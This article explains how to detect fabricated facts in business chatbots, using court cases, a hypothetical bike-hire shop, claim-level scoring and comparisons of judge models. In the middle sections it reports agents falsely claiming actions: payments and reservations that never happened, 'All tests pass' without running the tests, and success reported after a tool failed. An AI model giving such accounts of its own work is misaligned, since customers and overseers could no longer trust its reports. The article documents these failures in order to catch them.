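# Detecting fabricated facts in deployed chatbots using judge models and false-premise probes

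## What counts as an invented fact, and how it can be caught

Many businesses and public bodies run chatbots that answer questions about their prices, products and rules. A chatbot should keep to the facts the organisation supplies, but it sometimes invents a price or a service. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a well-known small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot's wrong answer cost the airline money.

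Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers at a discount after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page linked in the same reply, did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought full-fare tickets, applied for the discount within a week, and tried for the next few months to get it, without success.

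Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The link to the correct page did not help the airline's case, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

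Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. A language model may have made up the 90-day rule, or an employee may have written it into a script. Moffatt's loss is the same either way, but the two faults would need different repairs.

Courts have heard several more such cases since. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a beauty clinic liable for medical titles that its website chatbot had wrongly given to the clinic's directors, though it allowed an appeal. Another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier and Sanders, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026). Developers of general-purpose chatbots have done better. In May 2025 a Georgia judge found for OpenAI in a defamation suit, noting that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned"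 its user about inaccuracies (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). The Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a student's claim over false information about a university campus, partly because the provider had posted warnings and built in safeguards (Cai, *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*). These rulings are few and were made under very different laws, but the position of a company that uses a chatbot on its own website to serve its customers looks closer to Air Canada's than to OpenAI's.

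### Where the invention enters

A hypothetical bicycle-hire shop has four items on its full price list: city bike £18 a day, e-bike £35 a day, child seat £5 a day, and delivery within five miles £10. A customer types a question into the chatbot on the shop's website.

Along with the question, the language model behind the chatbot receives standing instructions from the shop or its supplier, such as to be polite, stick to the shop's business and offer to take a booking. In many systems, software also searches the shop's documents for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the model's input. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system may also call a tool, such as a booking calendar that returns the number of e-bikes free on Saturday. The documents and tool results are the *source data*, the records from which the chatbot should answer.

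The chatbot can also draw on information that nobody at the shop chose. The model's developer trained it on an enormous body of text, which may well have included the websites of other hire shops, with their prices and terms. Much of that information remains in the model as a kind of memory.

The model writes its answer a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Nothing in this process marks whether a figure came from the price list or from memory. If the list is available and the question is simple, the most likely figure is usually right. Errors occur when the search returns the wrong passage or none, when a tool fails, or when the model attaches one item's price to another. The model can still easily produce a plausible price in these cases, and an instruction to be helpful and win bookings does nothing to discourage it.

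Accurate records don't guarantee accurate answers either, as the Hamm case illustrates. The claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has put the judgment online. In April 2025 the clinic's chatbot was asked whether the clinic's two directors, known in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In Germany, a specialist (*Facharzt*) is a doctor who has completed recognised further training and passed an exam. The chatbot answered yes. In reply to two further questions, it described them as specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". Neither director had any specialist qualification, and the last two titles do not exist.

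All three answers ended with the offer of an appointment. The clinic told the court that the chatbot drew only on a searchable database of the clinic's own website texts and FAQs, and both sides agreed that these contained no false statement about the directors' titles. The clinic argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some mixture had caused the answer. Its website had at some point advertised that other doctors on its staff held a specialist title in plastic surgery, and the model may have transferred that title to the directors, but this is a guess.

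### False, unsupported, outdated, or better left unsaid

A statement is *supported*, or grounded, if it follows from the source data. A *fabricated fact* is a specific statement that the chatbot made up and presented as true, and that the source data does not support. Both definitions apply whether or not the statement is true.

In a simple case, the chatbot says the e-bike costs £25 a day when the listed price is £35. Anyone with the list can see that the statement is false.

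Now suppose the chatbot adds that every hire includes a free helmet. The staff do lend helmets, but nobody has ever written this down. The statement is true but unsupported, so under the definition it is still a fabricated fact. The chatbot was guessing. Many hire shops lend helmets, so this was a good guess, but a similar guess about deposits or insurance may be wrong. Someone who has only the source data cannot tell which guesses are right, which is a practical reason to check whether answers are supported before checking whether they are true. The standard does need some flexibility, since no sensible owner would object to the chatbot advising customers to bring a raincoat, even though no price list supports that advice.

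Outdated statements are a different problem from invented ones. Suppose the city bike used to cost £15, and last year's leaflet is still among the documents that the software searches. If the chatbot answers £15, it has copied an old price accurately rather than made one up. The customer still gets the wrong price, but the remedy is to remove outdated documents, and a checker who relies on the same leaflet will pass the answer as correct. If the leaflet had already been removed and the £15 came from the model's memory, the customer would see the same answer, but nothing would support it.

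Finally, a customer asks, "Are you open on Sundays?" The price list doesn't mention opening hours. This is an *unanswerable question*, one that assumes nothing false but that the source data cannot answer. The right response is an *abstention*: declining to answer or telling the customer that the information is not available. A chatbot that replies "Yes, from ten till four" has failed, even if the shop is open then. In the trade press, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls this kind of gap-filling "confabulation" and keeps "hallucination" for false output such as a made-up citation. The narrower terms are safer because "hallucination" ordinarily covers both, along with much else.

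### Questions that take something for granted

A *presupposition* is something a sentence takes for granted. If a customer asks "How much is the tandem?" at a shop that has no tandem, the question presupposes that the shop has one, though the customer hasn't exactly claimed that it does.

The usual test for a presupposition is to deny the sentence, or turn it into a question, and see what is still assumed. "The tandem costs £40", "The tandem doesn't cost £40" and "Does the tandem cost £40?" respectively assert, deny and ask about the price, but a speaker would use any of them only if they assumed there was a tandem. "Do you have a tandem?" doesn't assume this, and can be answered with a plain no.

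People often accept presuppositions without checking them, a habit linguists call accommodation. This is mostly reasonable, because stopping to verify each one would make conversation impossible, and a customer who mentions the tandem has presumably seen one somewhere. A new employee behind the counter might well look for the tandem's price before wondering whether there was a tandem at all.

A language model has a similar tendency to accept a question's premise. Its developer has trained it to be helpful, and in its training text a question beginning "How much is" is usually followed by a price. "The tandem is £40 a day" therefore fits the question, even though the shop does not hire out tandems. A good answer corrects the premise and says that the shop has city bikes at £18 and e-bikes at £35.

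This differs from the question about Sundays, where the chatbot has no information and should say so. The price list is complete, so the chatbot can tell from it that there is no tandem. If it replied only that the price is unavailable, the customer would still think there was one.

One question in the Hamm case, "Which specialist title do the two have?", assumed that they had one, and the chatbot answered with a title that does not exist. The wording does not fully explain the error, because the chatbot had already falsely answered yes to a question that assumed nothing.

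### Why one method is not enough

There are two main ways to catch fabricated facts. One is to have a *judge model*, usually a second language model, check the chatbot's answers against the source data and return a verdict on each. The judge often works claim by claim, where a *claim* is the smallest piece of an answer that can be checked as true or false by itself. Its verdicts on a random sample of ordinary conversations give an estimate of how often the chatbot invents things in normal use, which then needs correcting for the judge's own mistakes.

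The other way is to ask the chatbot about the tandem on purpose. A *false-premise probe* is a test question that assumes something the tester knows to be untrue. If the chatbot answers as though it were true, the tester has found a fault without waiting for a customer to find it.

Some arithmetic shows why the shop needs both. Suppose that one conversation in 500 includes a question about something the shop does not hire out, and that the chatbot invents a price every time. Suppose also that it makes no other errors. The owner runs a judge model over 200 conversations picked at random. The chance that none of them contains such a question is

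(1 − 1/500)^200 ≈ 0.67.

So about two-thirds of the time, even a perfect judge finds nothing wrong and the owner concludes that the chatbot is sound, although twenty probes would have exposed the fault in a few minutes.

But the owner would then have a failure rate of 100%, twenty out of twenty, for a chatbot that goes wrong in 0.2% of real conversations. To get from the first figure to the second, the owner must use the real conversations to find out how often customers ask this kind of question. Probes also test only what somebody thought to ask. A chatbot that handles the tandem question perfectly may still quote a family the e-bike rate for a city bike with a child seat, and a tester who asks only about non-existent products would miss that error.

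The Hamm judgment gives companies a legal reason to probe their chatbots before launch, at least if it survives any appeal. The court held that the clinic should have made sure before launch that its chatbot gave no false answers about specialist titles, because prospective patients were obviously going to ask about them. After the complaint, the clinic fixed the problem easily enough by adding an instruction to answer neutrally any question containing the word *Facharzt* and a filter to suppress the word in replies.

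The court did not decide whether a company is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with a slanted question. It did not need to, because it found that the questions put to the clinic's chatbot were neither slanted nor suggestive, including the one that assumed a title. A probe is therefore most informative when a customer could ask it in good faith, such as a request for a tandem at a bicycle shop.

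## Checking an answer against the source data, claim by claim

A customer asks the hire shop's chatbot about an e-bike for Saturday, and it replies, "The e-bike costs £35 a day and has a 60-mile range, weekend hires get 20% off, and I've reserved one for you." The price is right, but the shop's records don't give a range, the shop has no weekend discount, and the chatbot made no booking.

A single verdict of "true" or "false" would hide most of this, so checkers usually work claim by claim. They first have to choose the evidence to test the claims against, because that choice determines which errors they can find.

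### Which records to use

The narrowest source to check an answer against is the set of passages that the search software gave the model for that question. These passages are short and easy to save, and comparing the answer with them is a fair test because the model otherwise had only its memory to go on. In *RealWorldShop*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a shopping assistant that must trace any claim about a specific product to the latest records it retrieved. Software rewrites unsupported claims as uncertain ones before the customer sees them.

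The trouble is that an answer copied from an outdated document, such as last year's leaflet with its £15 city bike, will pass.

Models often repeat errors from outdated documents, even when they answer correctly without them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions from medicine, law, software and platform policy whose correct answers had changed over time. They looked for cases in which a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after reading one outdated document. When the prompt didn't tell the models to trust the document, a Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers this way and a Qwen model lost 37%. When the prompt told them to follow it, they lost 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

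Shops normally instruct their chatbots to follow the shop's documents, so the higher figures are probably the relevant ones. A shop's chatbot is also worse placed than the models in the experiment, which had the right answer in memory, because no model has this year's price for a city bike at one particular shop in memory.

Putting a date on each document helps only a little. For 50 of the questions, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date on which the model had to answer, and the models adapted only slightly. When the text also stated when the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50 depending on the format. Document dates are also unreliable because, as *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out, facts in the same document can expire at different times. The shop would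 do better to store a start and end date beside each price. These experiments tested models that answer questions, not judges, but a judge that has only the leaflet is no better placed to spot the error.

The checker can instead compare answers with the whole catalogue, meaning every current price, product record and policy page. This catches the £15 answer, as well as answers that were wrong because the search missed the right page. The checker needs the catalogue as it stood when the chatbot answered. If the e-bike goes up to £38 in July, a checker using the July list will mark every correct June answer about its price as false. A large catalogue also won't fit into a judge's input, so someone has to write a lookup that finds the right record, and this lookup can fail in the same ways as the chatbot's own search.

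Even a perfect catalogue can't show whether "I've reserved one for you" is true. The checker needs the log of tool calls and their results, and sometimes the state of the booking system when the chatbot answered, because a claim such as "We have two e-bikes left on Saturday" may be true at noon and false by one o'clock.

False reports of this kind are well documented. In a test from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling tools) clicked "Pay" on a travel-booking site and reported a payment confirmation message that had never appeared. After another click, the browser was still on the payment page, but the agent claimed to see the reservation details. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent that announced "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files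 but never run them. In both cases the final message is plausible, and a reader can find the error only by checking the log.

It is still worth saving the retrieved passages, because comparing them with the catalogue helps to locate the fault. If the catalogue has the right price and the passages don't, the search needs repair. If both have it, the model misused what it had. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, turned this kind of diagnosis into a taxonomy of sixteen error types, grouped by the stage that caused them:

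- **Chunking.** Software cuts the documents into passages, and a bad cut can separate a price from the name of the bike.
- **Retrieval.** The search misses the right passage or returns ones that are only loosely related.
- **Reranking.** A second model reorders the passages and may drop the one that mattered.
- **Generation.** The model has what it needs but misreads it, miscalculates, leaves something out or makes something up, or it answers when it should have abstained.

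Leung and colleagues ran a typical RAG system on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. An automatic classifier judged 832 of the answers wrong and sorted them by their main fault. Only 34 of these, about 4%, were mainly fabricated content, while in 229 the search had missed the right passage. They conclude that fabrication receives too much attention in RAG systems.

That conclusion depends heavily on how they count. Their category covers only questions that the documents can answer, and they assign each error to the earliest stage that went wrong. In one of their examples, the documents did not give the stock exchange where a company trades, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange" because some irrelevant passages mentioned New York. They classify this as a reranking error, but it is an invented fact both to a customer and under the definition used here. The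 classifier also matched human annotators on the type of error only 40% of the time.

The taxonomy is more convincing as a guide to repairs. After its authors cut the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Cases of fabricated content rose from 34 to 53, perhaps because some questions that had failed at earlier stages now reached the last one. The sixteen types exclude faults in the documents themselves, such as outdated information.

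### When a missing entry means "no"

The price list doesn't include a tandem, so the shop has none to hire. The list also doesn't give the e-bike's range, but we can't infer anything about the battery from that.

Database researchers call these two ways of reading a gap the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything absent from the records is false, and the *open-world assumption*, under which it is unknown. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) consider the closed-world assumption reasonable for databases such as a company's complete record of orders, but they regard both assumptions as extreme. A system that treats every gap as false will deny facts that nobody has recorded yet, while one that treats every gap as unknown can never treat a missing record as grounds for answering "no".

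The second mistake can be dangerous. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) gives the example of a table of foods and their allergens. A closed-world search for gluten-free products returns soy sauce, cream and peanuts, although soy sauce and cream may contain gluten that nobody has entered in the table. If the hire shop's records give no weight limit for the child seat, the chatbot must not tell a parent that the seat has no limit.

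The usual solution is to declare which parts of the records are complete, but this works only where a complete list makes sense. One can list every member of the United Nations, as Razniewski and colleagues note, but it is unclear what a full list of Einstein's hobbies would contain. Similarly, a bike shop can list every bike it hires out, but a complete list of an e-bike's features is harder to define because there is always another one to ask about. The owner might write: "The price list is complete for what we hire out and what we charge. It is not complete for product features, opening hours or anything the staff lend for free."

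A judge model that has read this declaration may still not apply it. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) contains 320 short scenarios, such as a piece of software that has passed its tests but has no recorded approval for release. Each scenario has three versions with the same facts but a different rule for missing information, stated in the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 94% of all the questions correctly. But when the prompt declared only some of the records complete and the missing fact fell within the complete part, it gave the correct answer, "false", only 62% of the time, and Mistral Medium 3.5 did so 57% of the time. Both models tended to answer "unknown" instead, and both were always right when the missing fact fell outside the complete part. Llama 4 Scout did badly on both kinds of question, but Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right, so the questions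 were probably clear enough.

A judge with this weakness would report that it could not tell whether an invented tandem was real. The shop can avoid the problem by using ordinary code to search the complete list and a model only to match names, since a customer may call a tandem "a bicycle made for two".

The distinction between products and features matters most when a chatbot denies something, since an invented product and an invented feature both count as fabricated facts. "We don't hire out tandems" is supported because the list of bikes is complete, but "The e-bike has no lights" is unsupported even though the records mention no lights, because they may not list every feature. Leung and colleagues found a chatbot making this error when it stated that a company had raised no funds in December 2018, although the documents didn't cover the matter.

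### From an answer to a score

*FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) introduced the practice of splitting a text into small claims and scoring the share that a source supports, and first applied it to biographies. Most later methods follow the same outline. The version below also sorts the claims by type so that a model judges as few of them as possible, a step taken from *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026).

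First, a model reads the chatbot's answer and lists its claims. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the model adds the missing subject to a fragment such as "has a 60-mile range". It may also need the customer's question, for example if the customer mentioned there that a reservation was for Saturday and the answer doesn't repeat the day. The model leaves out anything that can't be checked, such as "Happy to help!" or an invitation to imagine a day by the river. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every sentence as a checkable claim penalises models unfairly.

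The next step is to classify each claim as a number, an action or a description. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's numeric claims cover prices, stock and cart totals, which code can compare directly with the records. The £35 claim is numeric, and so is the weekend discount, which implies a Saturday price of 0.8 × £35 = £28. The price list includes every price the shop charges and has only the £35 rate, so the discount is false. The 60-mile range also contains a number, but the shop has no range field for code to check it against, so it goes to the judge as a description.

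To check a claim that the agent took an action, code looks for a matching call in the tool log. The call must come before the claim. In one of Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's test conversations, an agent said it had added a cap and a beanie to the customer's cart. This was false at the time, although the agent did make calls to add items later. The call must also have succeeded. *HINTBench* (2026) has a separate label for agents that report success after a tool has returned a failure, such as an email that was never sent or an order still in draft. The code should ignore offers and plans. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) excludes statements of intent from its rule for detecting fabricated tool use, so "I can reserve one for you" would not count as a false report.

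That leaves only the descriptions for the judge, which compares each one with the relevant product record and labels it *supported*, *embellished*, *contradicted* or *ungrounded*. Suppose the shop had a product page giving the e-bike's range as "up to 40 miles". "It goes up to 40 miles" would be supported, "It glides effortlessly for 40 miles" embellished, and "It has a 60-mile range" contradicted. "The battery is waterproof" would be ungrounded, because the page has nothing about waterproofing. The shop actually has no such page, so the 60-mile claim is ungrounded rather than contradicted.

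| Claim with its context restored | Type | Checker and evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's e-bike costs £35 a day | Number | Code, price list | Supported |
| The shop's e-bike has a range of 60 miles | Description | Judge, product records | Ungrounded |
| The shop takes 20% off weekend hires | Number | Code, price list | Contradicted |
| The chatbot has reserved an e-bike for this customer for Saturday | Action | Code, tool log | No reservation call |

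The last step combines the verdicts. If V is the set of checkable claims and B the set of violations among them, the score is

H = 1 − |B|/|V|.

Here |V| = 4 and |B| = 3, so H = 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

Code should do as much of the checking as possible because it costs little to run, gives the same verdict every time and doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. But a model still has to extract the claims, and if it misses one, such as a claim about a reservation, the code won't check the logs for it.

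H also gives every claim equal weight. A customer may forgive a poor guess about the battery, but not a wasted trip to collect a bike that nobody set aside. It is therefore better to report the three types separately, as Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde do, and to use H only as a summary. An answer with no checkable claims, such as "I'm afraid I don't have that information", has no score because |V| = 0. The shop should count such answers separately, because treating them as perfect would reward a chatbot that never answers anything.

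### Eight agents in a synthetic shop

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde tested their method on an artificial online shop with 10,000 products in 19 categories, in proportions averaged from six real retailers. They used eight agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 20 to 35 billion parameters. Each agent went through 160 trials: 100 general shopping trips, 50 grocery trips and 10 requests for politically sensitive merchandise, to see whether it would refuse.

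Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the customer and also served as the main judge. For each shopping trip, the software drew up a hidden list of products the customer wanted and a schedule for mentioning them. The agent could search the catalogue, look up a product's details, change the cart and so on, while the software recorded every call. The researchers could reconstruct the cart at any point in the conversation by replaying the successful calls in order.

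They then asked which questions about a conversation an evaluator could settle with different amounts of evidence. The "transcript" includes the messages, tool calls and tool results. "Shop state" adds the catalogue, the hidden list and the reason the conversation ended. The "full record" adds the schedule, the calls expected at each turn and the simulated customer's frustration ratings. The table gives six of their ten questions. "Rule" means fixed code settles the question, "model" means a model settles it with the right evidence, and "mixed" means both contribute. "Guess" means the evaluator lacks the evidence for a proper check.

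| Question | Final cart | Transcript | Shop state | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cart hold exactly the right items? | Rule | Guess | Rule | Rule |
| Did the agent do what it announced? | – | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Are its prices, stock and totals right? | – | Guess | Mixed | Mixed |
| Do the records support its descriptions? | – | Guess | Model | Model |
| Did its searches find what the customer had asked for so far? | – | Guess | Guess | Rule |
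| Was the customer frustrated? | – | Guess | – | Model |

Adding the catalogue helps most with detecting invented facts, because the judge can then check prices and descriptions instead of guessing. The comparison may slightly understate the transcript's usefulness, since the transcript contains the search results an agent would quote from. Still, it suggests that a shop can do most of this checking with records it could reasonably keep. The hidden list and the schedule exist only in a simulation, and the judge doesn't need them to assess whether the agent's claims are true.

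The agents' error rates varied far more for product descriptions than for numbers. Averaged over conversations, unsupported product attributes made up 5.0% of descriptive claims for the best agent and 25.2% for the worst. Numeric error rates ranged from 1.1% to 4.5%. Agents claimed to have taken actions they had not taken at rates between 5.0% and 15.8%.

Two agents account for the wide range in descriptions. Qwen3 30B was at 25.2% and GPT-OSS 20B at 23.6%, while the other six were all between 5.0% and 6.3%. These two had unremarkable rates on numbers, at 2.9% and 3.3%, so checking only their prices would have made them seem as reliable as the rest.

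Checking only the sales would have been no better. GPT-OSS filled the cart with exactly the right items in 54% of its shopping trips, the second-highest rate of the eight models. In one conversation it sold a customer the right sweets in the right quantities, but it had earlier described a different product, some liquorice twists, as "slightly crunchy" when the catalogue listed them as chewy. Every descriptive claim the judge checked in that conversation was a violation.

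These rates come with several caveats. The shop was synthetic, its prices and stock never changed, and it had no delivery terms or returns policy for the agents to misquote. On the shopping and grocery trips, customers asked only for things in the catalogue, so the results don't show how the agents would handle a request for something the shop didn't sell. The simulated customer was also too helpful, sometimes giving an exact product name after a failed search. The models had at most 35 billion parameters, making them much smaller than those behind the leading commercial assistants.

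The most serious caveat is that nobody had calibrated the judge against human labels. When GPT-5.4 rescored conversations from two of the agents, its average for H was 0.85, compared with 0.90 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.60. In a manual review of some of the larger disagreements, GPT-5.4 was stricter about unsupported attributes. The true rates could therefore be well above or below 5% and 25%. The gap between the two worst agents and the others is more believable, because the same judge scored them all. The contrast between descriptions and numbers is harder to interpret, since a model judged the descriptions and code checked the numbers.

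Yang and colleagues compared their judge with people on 150 conversations and found exact agreement 88% to 97% of the time. But their judge rated qualities such as how well the assistant understood the customer's needs, which is a different task from deciding whether a product record supports a claim.

The checking itself was affordable. Extracting and judging the claims cost a median of $17.79 per agent, or about 11 cents a conversation.

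### Bad splits, opinions and padding

The score depends on how the extracting model splits the text into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) tried several splitting methods on the same set of biographies and got different FActScores from each. With one method, the original sentences supported only 86% of the resulting claims, so the splitting had introduced fabrications. For instance, a splitter might turn "weekend hires get 20% off" into "all hires get 20% off", and the error would be counted against the chatbot. The paper recommends first checking each claim against the original sentence and discarding those that don't follow from it.

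The score also depends on how finely the answer is split into claims. Suppose a chatbot says "The e-bike costs £35 a day with a child seat included," and the price is right but the seat is not included. Scored as a single claim, the sentence is false, and the chatbot gets no credit for the price. *TriQua* (2026) describes this problem and proposes a way of giving partial credit. Splitting the answer into smaller claims avoids the problem but loses context that often determines whether a claim is true.

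An answer can be wrong even when every claim in it passes the check. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that mixes up two men named Dick Hanley, an American football figure and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each statement for one man or the other, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%. The same problem would arise if a hire shop that delivers bikes for £10 opened a second branch with city bikes at £15 and no delivery. An answer offering a £15 bike with £10 delivery would combine two correct prices into a hire that neither branch provides. To catch this, the model that extracts the claims has to include the branch in each one, or the judge has to read the full answer as well as the separate claims.

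Some claims interpret facts rather than report them. For a typical sales line such as "The e-bike is the best choice for families", it isn't obvious what evidence would count as support. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in an AI tool that summarises calls to contact centres. The tool produces claims such as "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage", when the customer may have mentioned a dentist and then changed plan without linking the two.

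Without guidance, Shin and colleagues' annotators agreed little on which claims were factual. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.28. The researchers then wrote a guideline that had annotators break each claim into parts. Annotators looked for explicit mentions of concrete things like "plan" and "dentist", accepted implied evidence for feelings or preferences, and checked separately whether the conversation supported the link between the parts. Kappa rose to 0.58. It reached 0.82 only after the researchers dropped the claims that people could reasonably read either way, most of which concerned a customer's feelings or reasons. The best judge model then scored 0.86 on F1, which combines the share of non-factual claims it caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

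Dropping ambiguous claims is sensible when building a benchmark, since they have no correct label, but it makes the task look easier than it is. A shop can't drop them from its customers' conversations, but it can separate fact from opinion. "The e-bike is best for families because it takes two child seats" contains one checkable claim, about the seats, and a recommendation that the shop can leave out of V. If two employees with the price list in front of them can't agree on a claim, the judge's verdict on it isn't very reliable either.

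Finally, a chatbot can raise its score without correcting any errors, because H is a proportion and adding supported claims increases it. Suppose the chatbot follows its answer about the e-bike with "We hire out bikes. City bikes are £18 a day, a child seat is £5, and delivery within five miles is £10." These four supported claims raise H from 0.25 to 1 − 3/8 ≈ 0.63, even though the customer still has no reservation.

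Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that trivial or repeated claims can inflate a FActScore. Biographies from an ordinary Mistral model averaged 54%. A version trained to write statements that are true of almost anyone scored 83%, and one trained to repeat itself scored 78%. When they put errors into accurate biographies and then added filler, the corrupted texts could score higher than the originals.

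Their remedy is a filter between the splitting and the checking. It removes any claim that follows from another and gives little weight to claims a reader could have guessed from the topic alone. With the filter, the ordinary biographies scored 50%, the obvious ones 36% and the repetitive ones 22%. In the shop's case, it would probably discard "We hire out bikes" but keep the three prices, which are specific and true, even though the customer didn't ask for them. Jiang and colleagues allow for an extra check on relevance, which a shop would need.

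Padding may also influence the judge directly. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tests automatic scorers by adding phrases with no factual content to a summary, including one asserting that the summary agrees with the document. A shop can test its own judge the same way by adding "All of this information comes from our price list" to a few answers it knows are wrong. If any verdict changes, the judge is responding to the reassurance.

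A simpler safeguard is to report, alongside H, the share of answers with at least one violation. Padding can't improve that figure, because the answer about the e-bike counts as one bad answer with or without the extra prices. But long answers have more chances to go wrong, so it is best to compare chatbots on answers of similar length.

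## Choosing a judge model

Code can check the hire shop's prices and booking log, but the shop needs a judge model to decide whether a product record supports a descriptive claim such as "The battery is waterproof". The most expensive candidates cost over a hundred times as much as the cheapest, and judges with identical scores can make opposite mistakes.

### The options

The most familiar kind of judge is a general language model that is prompted with instructions, evidence and the answer to be checked, and writes a verdict with reasons. It can handle any question the operator can put into words, but it is slow and relatively expensive.

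An *entailment model* is much smaller and only estimates the probability that one text implies another. The shop would give it a product record and a claim. It takes no instructions, so the shop can't specify that the price list is complete. The model may therefore assign a low probability to the true statement "We don't hire out tandems".

A *decision model* takes instructions and evidence as input, like a general model, but it only chooses from a fixed set of labels and returns a probability for each. It is fast and cheap to run, but it doesn't explain its choices.

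The shop can also combine judges. A *panel* gives the same claim to several judges and uses the majority verdict. A *cascade* starts with one judge and passes the claim to another only if the first judge's confidence is low.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the fees in this table.

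| Judge | Input | Output | Fee per 1,000 verdicts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Instructions, evidence, answer | Verdict and reasons | $0.40 to $12 | Confident mistakes; some models flag many sound answers |
| Entailment model | Two short texts | Probability that one implies the other | None; runs on a laptop | Passes fluent inventions, fails on long documents |
| Decision model | Instructions, evidence, answer | Label and probability | $0.03 to $0.41 | Varies; the cheapest misses isolated or subtle errors |
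| Panel | As for its members | Majority verdict | Sum of its members' fees | Members make the same mistake |
| Cascade | As for its members | One judge's verdict | Depends on how often it needs the second judge | Confident errors by the first judge go through |

### One score, opposite errors

Liu and colleagues assembled 9,852 test items from six datasets, covering five kinds of error. They ran decision models from five companies: pplx (Perplexity), jev (TypeSafe AI), d1 (Liquid AI), clef (Cloudflare) and gpt-6-luna (OpenAI). For comparison, they asked gpt-6-sol, a general OpenAI model, for a verdict and a probability without an explanation.

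The part closest to the shop's problem contains 2,675 answers that older language models wrote from supplied sources. Annotators had found unsupported content in 943 of them.

| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Fee per 1,000 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.03 | 0.34 s |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $4.10 | 2.00 s |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.08 | 0.28 s |
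| d1 | 41% | 7% | 75.8% | $0.07 | 0.32 s |
| clef | 60% | 3% | 68.2% | $0.41 | 0.62 s |
| gpt-6-luna | 2% | 70% | 64.0% | $0.16 | 0.26 s |

The *miss rate* is the share of fabrications that the judge passes, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound answers that it flags. *Balanced accuracy* averages the judge's success on the two groups:

balanced accuracy = ½ [(1 − miss rate) + (1 − false-alarm rate)].

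Balanced accuracy is ½ (0.685 + 0.968) ≈ 0.827 for pplx and ½ (0.941 + 0.712) ≈ 0.827 for gpt-6-sol. This measure is useful because it doesn't reward a judge for passing everything. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are sound, a judge that passes every answer is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. However, any two judges whose error rates have the same sum get the same score, even if they tend to make different kinds of errors.

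Suppose the hire shop's chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 contain a fabrication. At these error rates, gpt-6-sol would catch 47 of the 50 but also flag about 274 sound answers, so the staff would have about 321 answers to read. With pplx, they would read about 64 answers and find 34 of the 50 fabrications. This makes gpt-6-sol better suited to a check before launch, when missing a fabrication may be worse than spending an afternoon reading, and pplx better suited to a small team that has to follow up every flag. With either judge, the share of flagged answers is not a fair estimate of how often the chatbot fabricates facts until the shop corrects it for the judge's errors.

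pplx looks weaker when the results are broken down by the model that wrote the answers. Its balanced accuracy was 85% on answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models but 54% on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. gpt-6-sol scored 80% on the same GPT answers. The GPT models probably made few errors, which would make the 54% unreliable, but a breakdown by number of unsupported passages also suggests that pplx is weaker. When an answer contained just one unsupported passage, pplx caught it 57% of the time and gpt-6-sol 91%. With three or more, the rates were 96% and 99%. A good modern chatbot is likely to make isolated errors, which pplx is more likely to miss.

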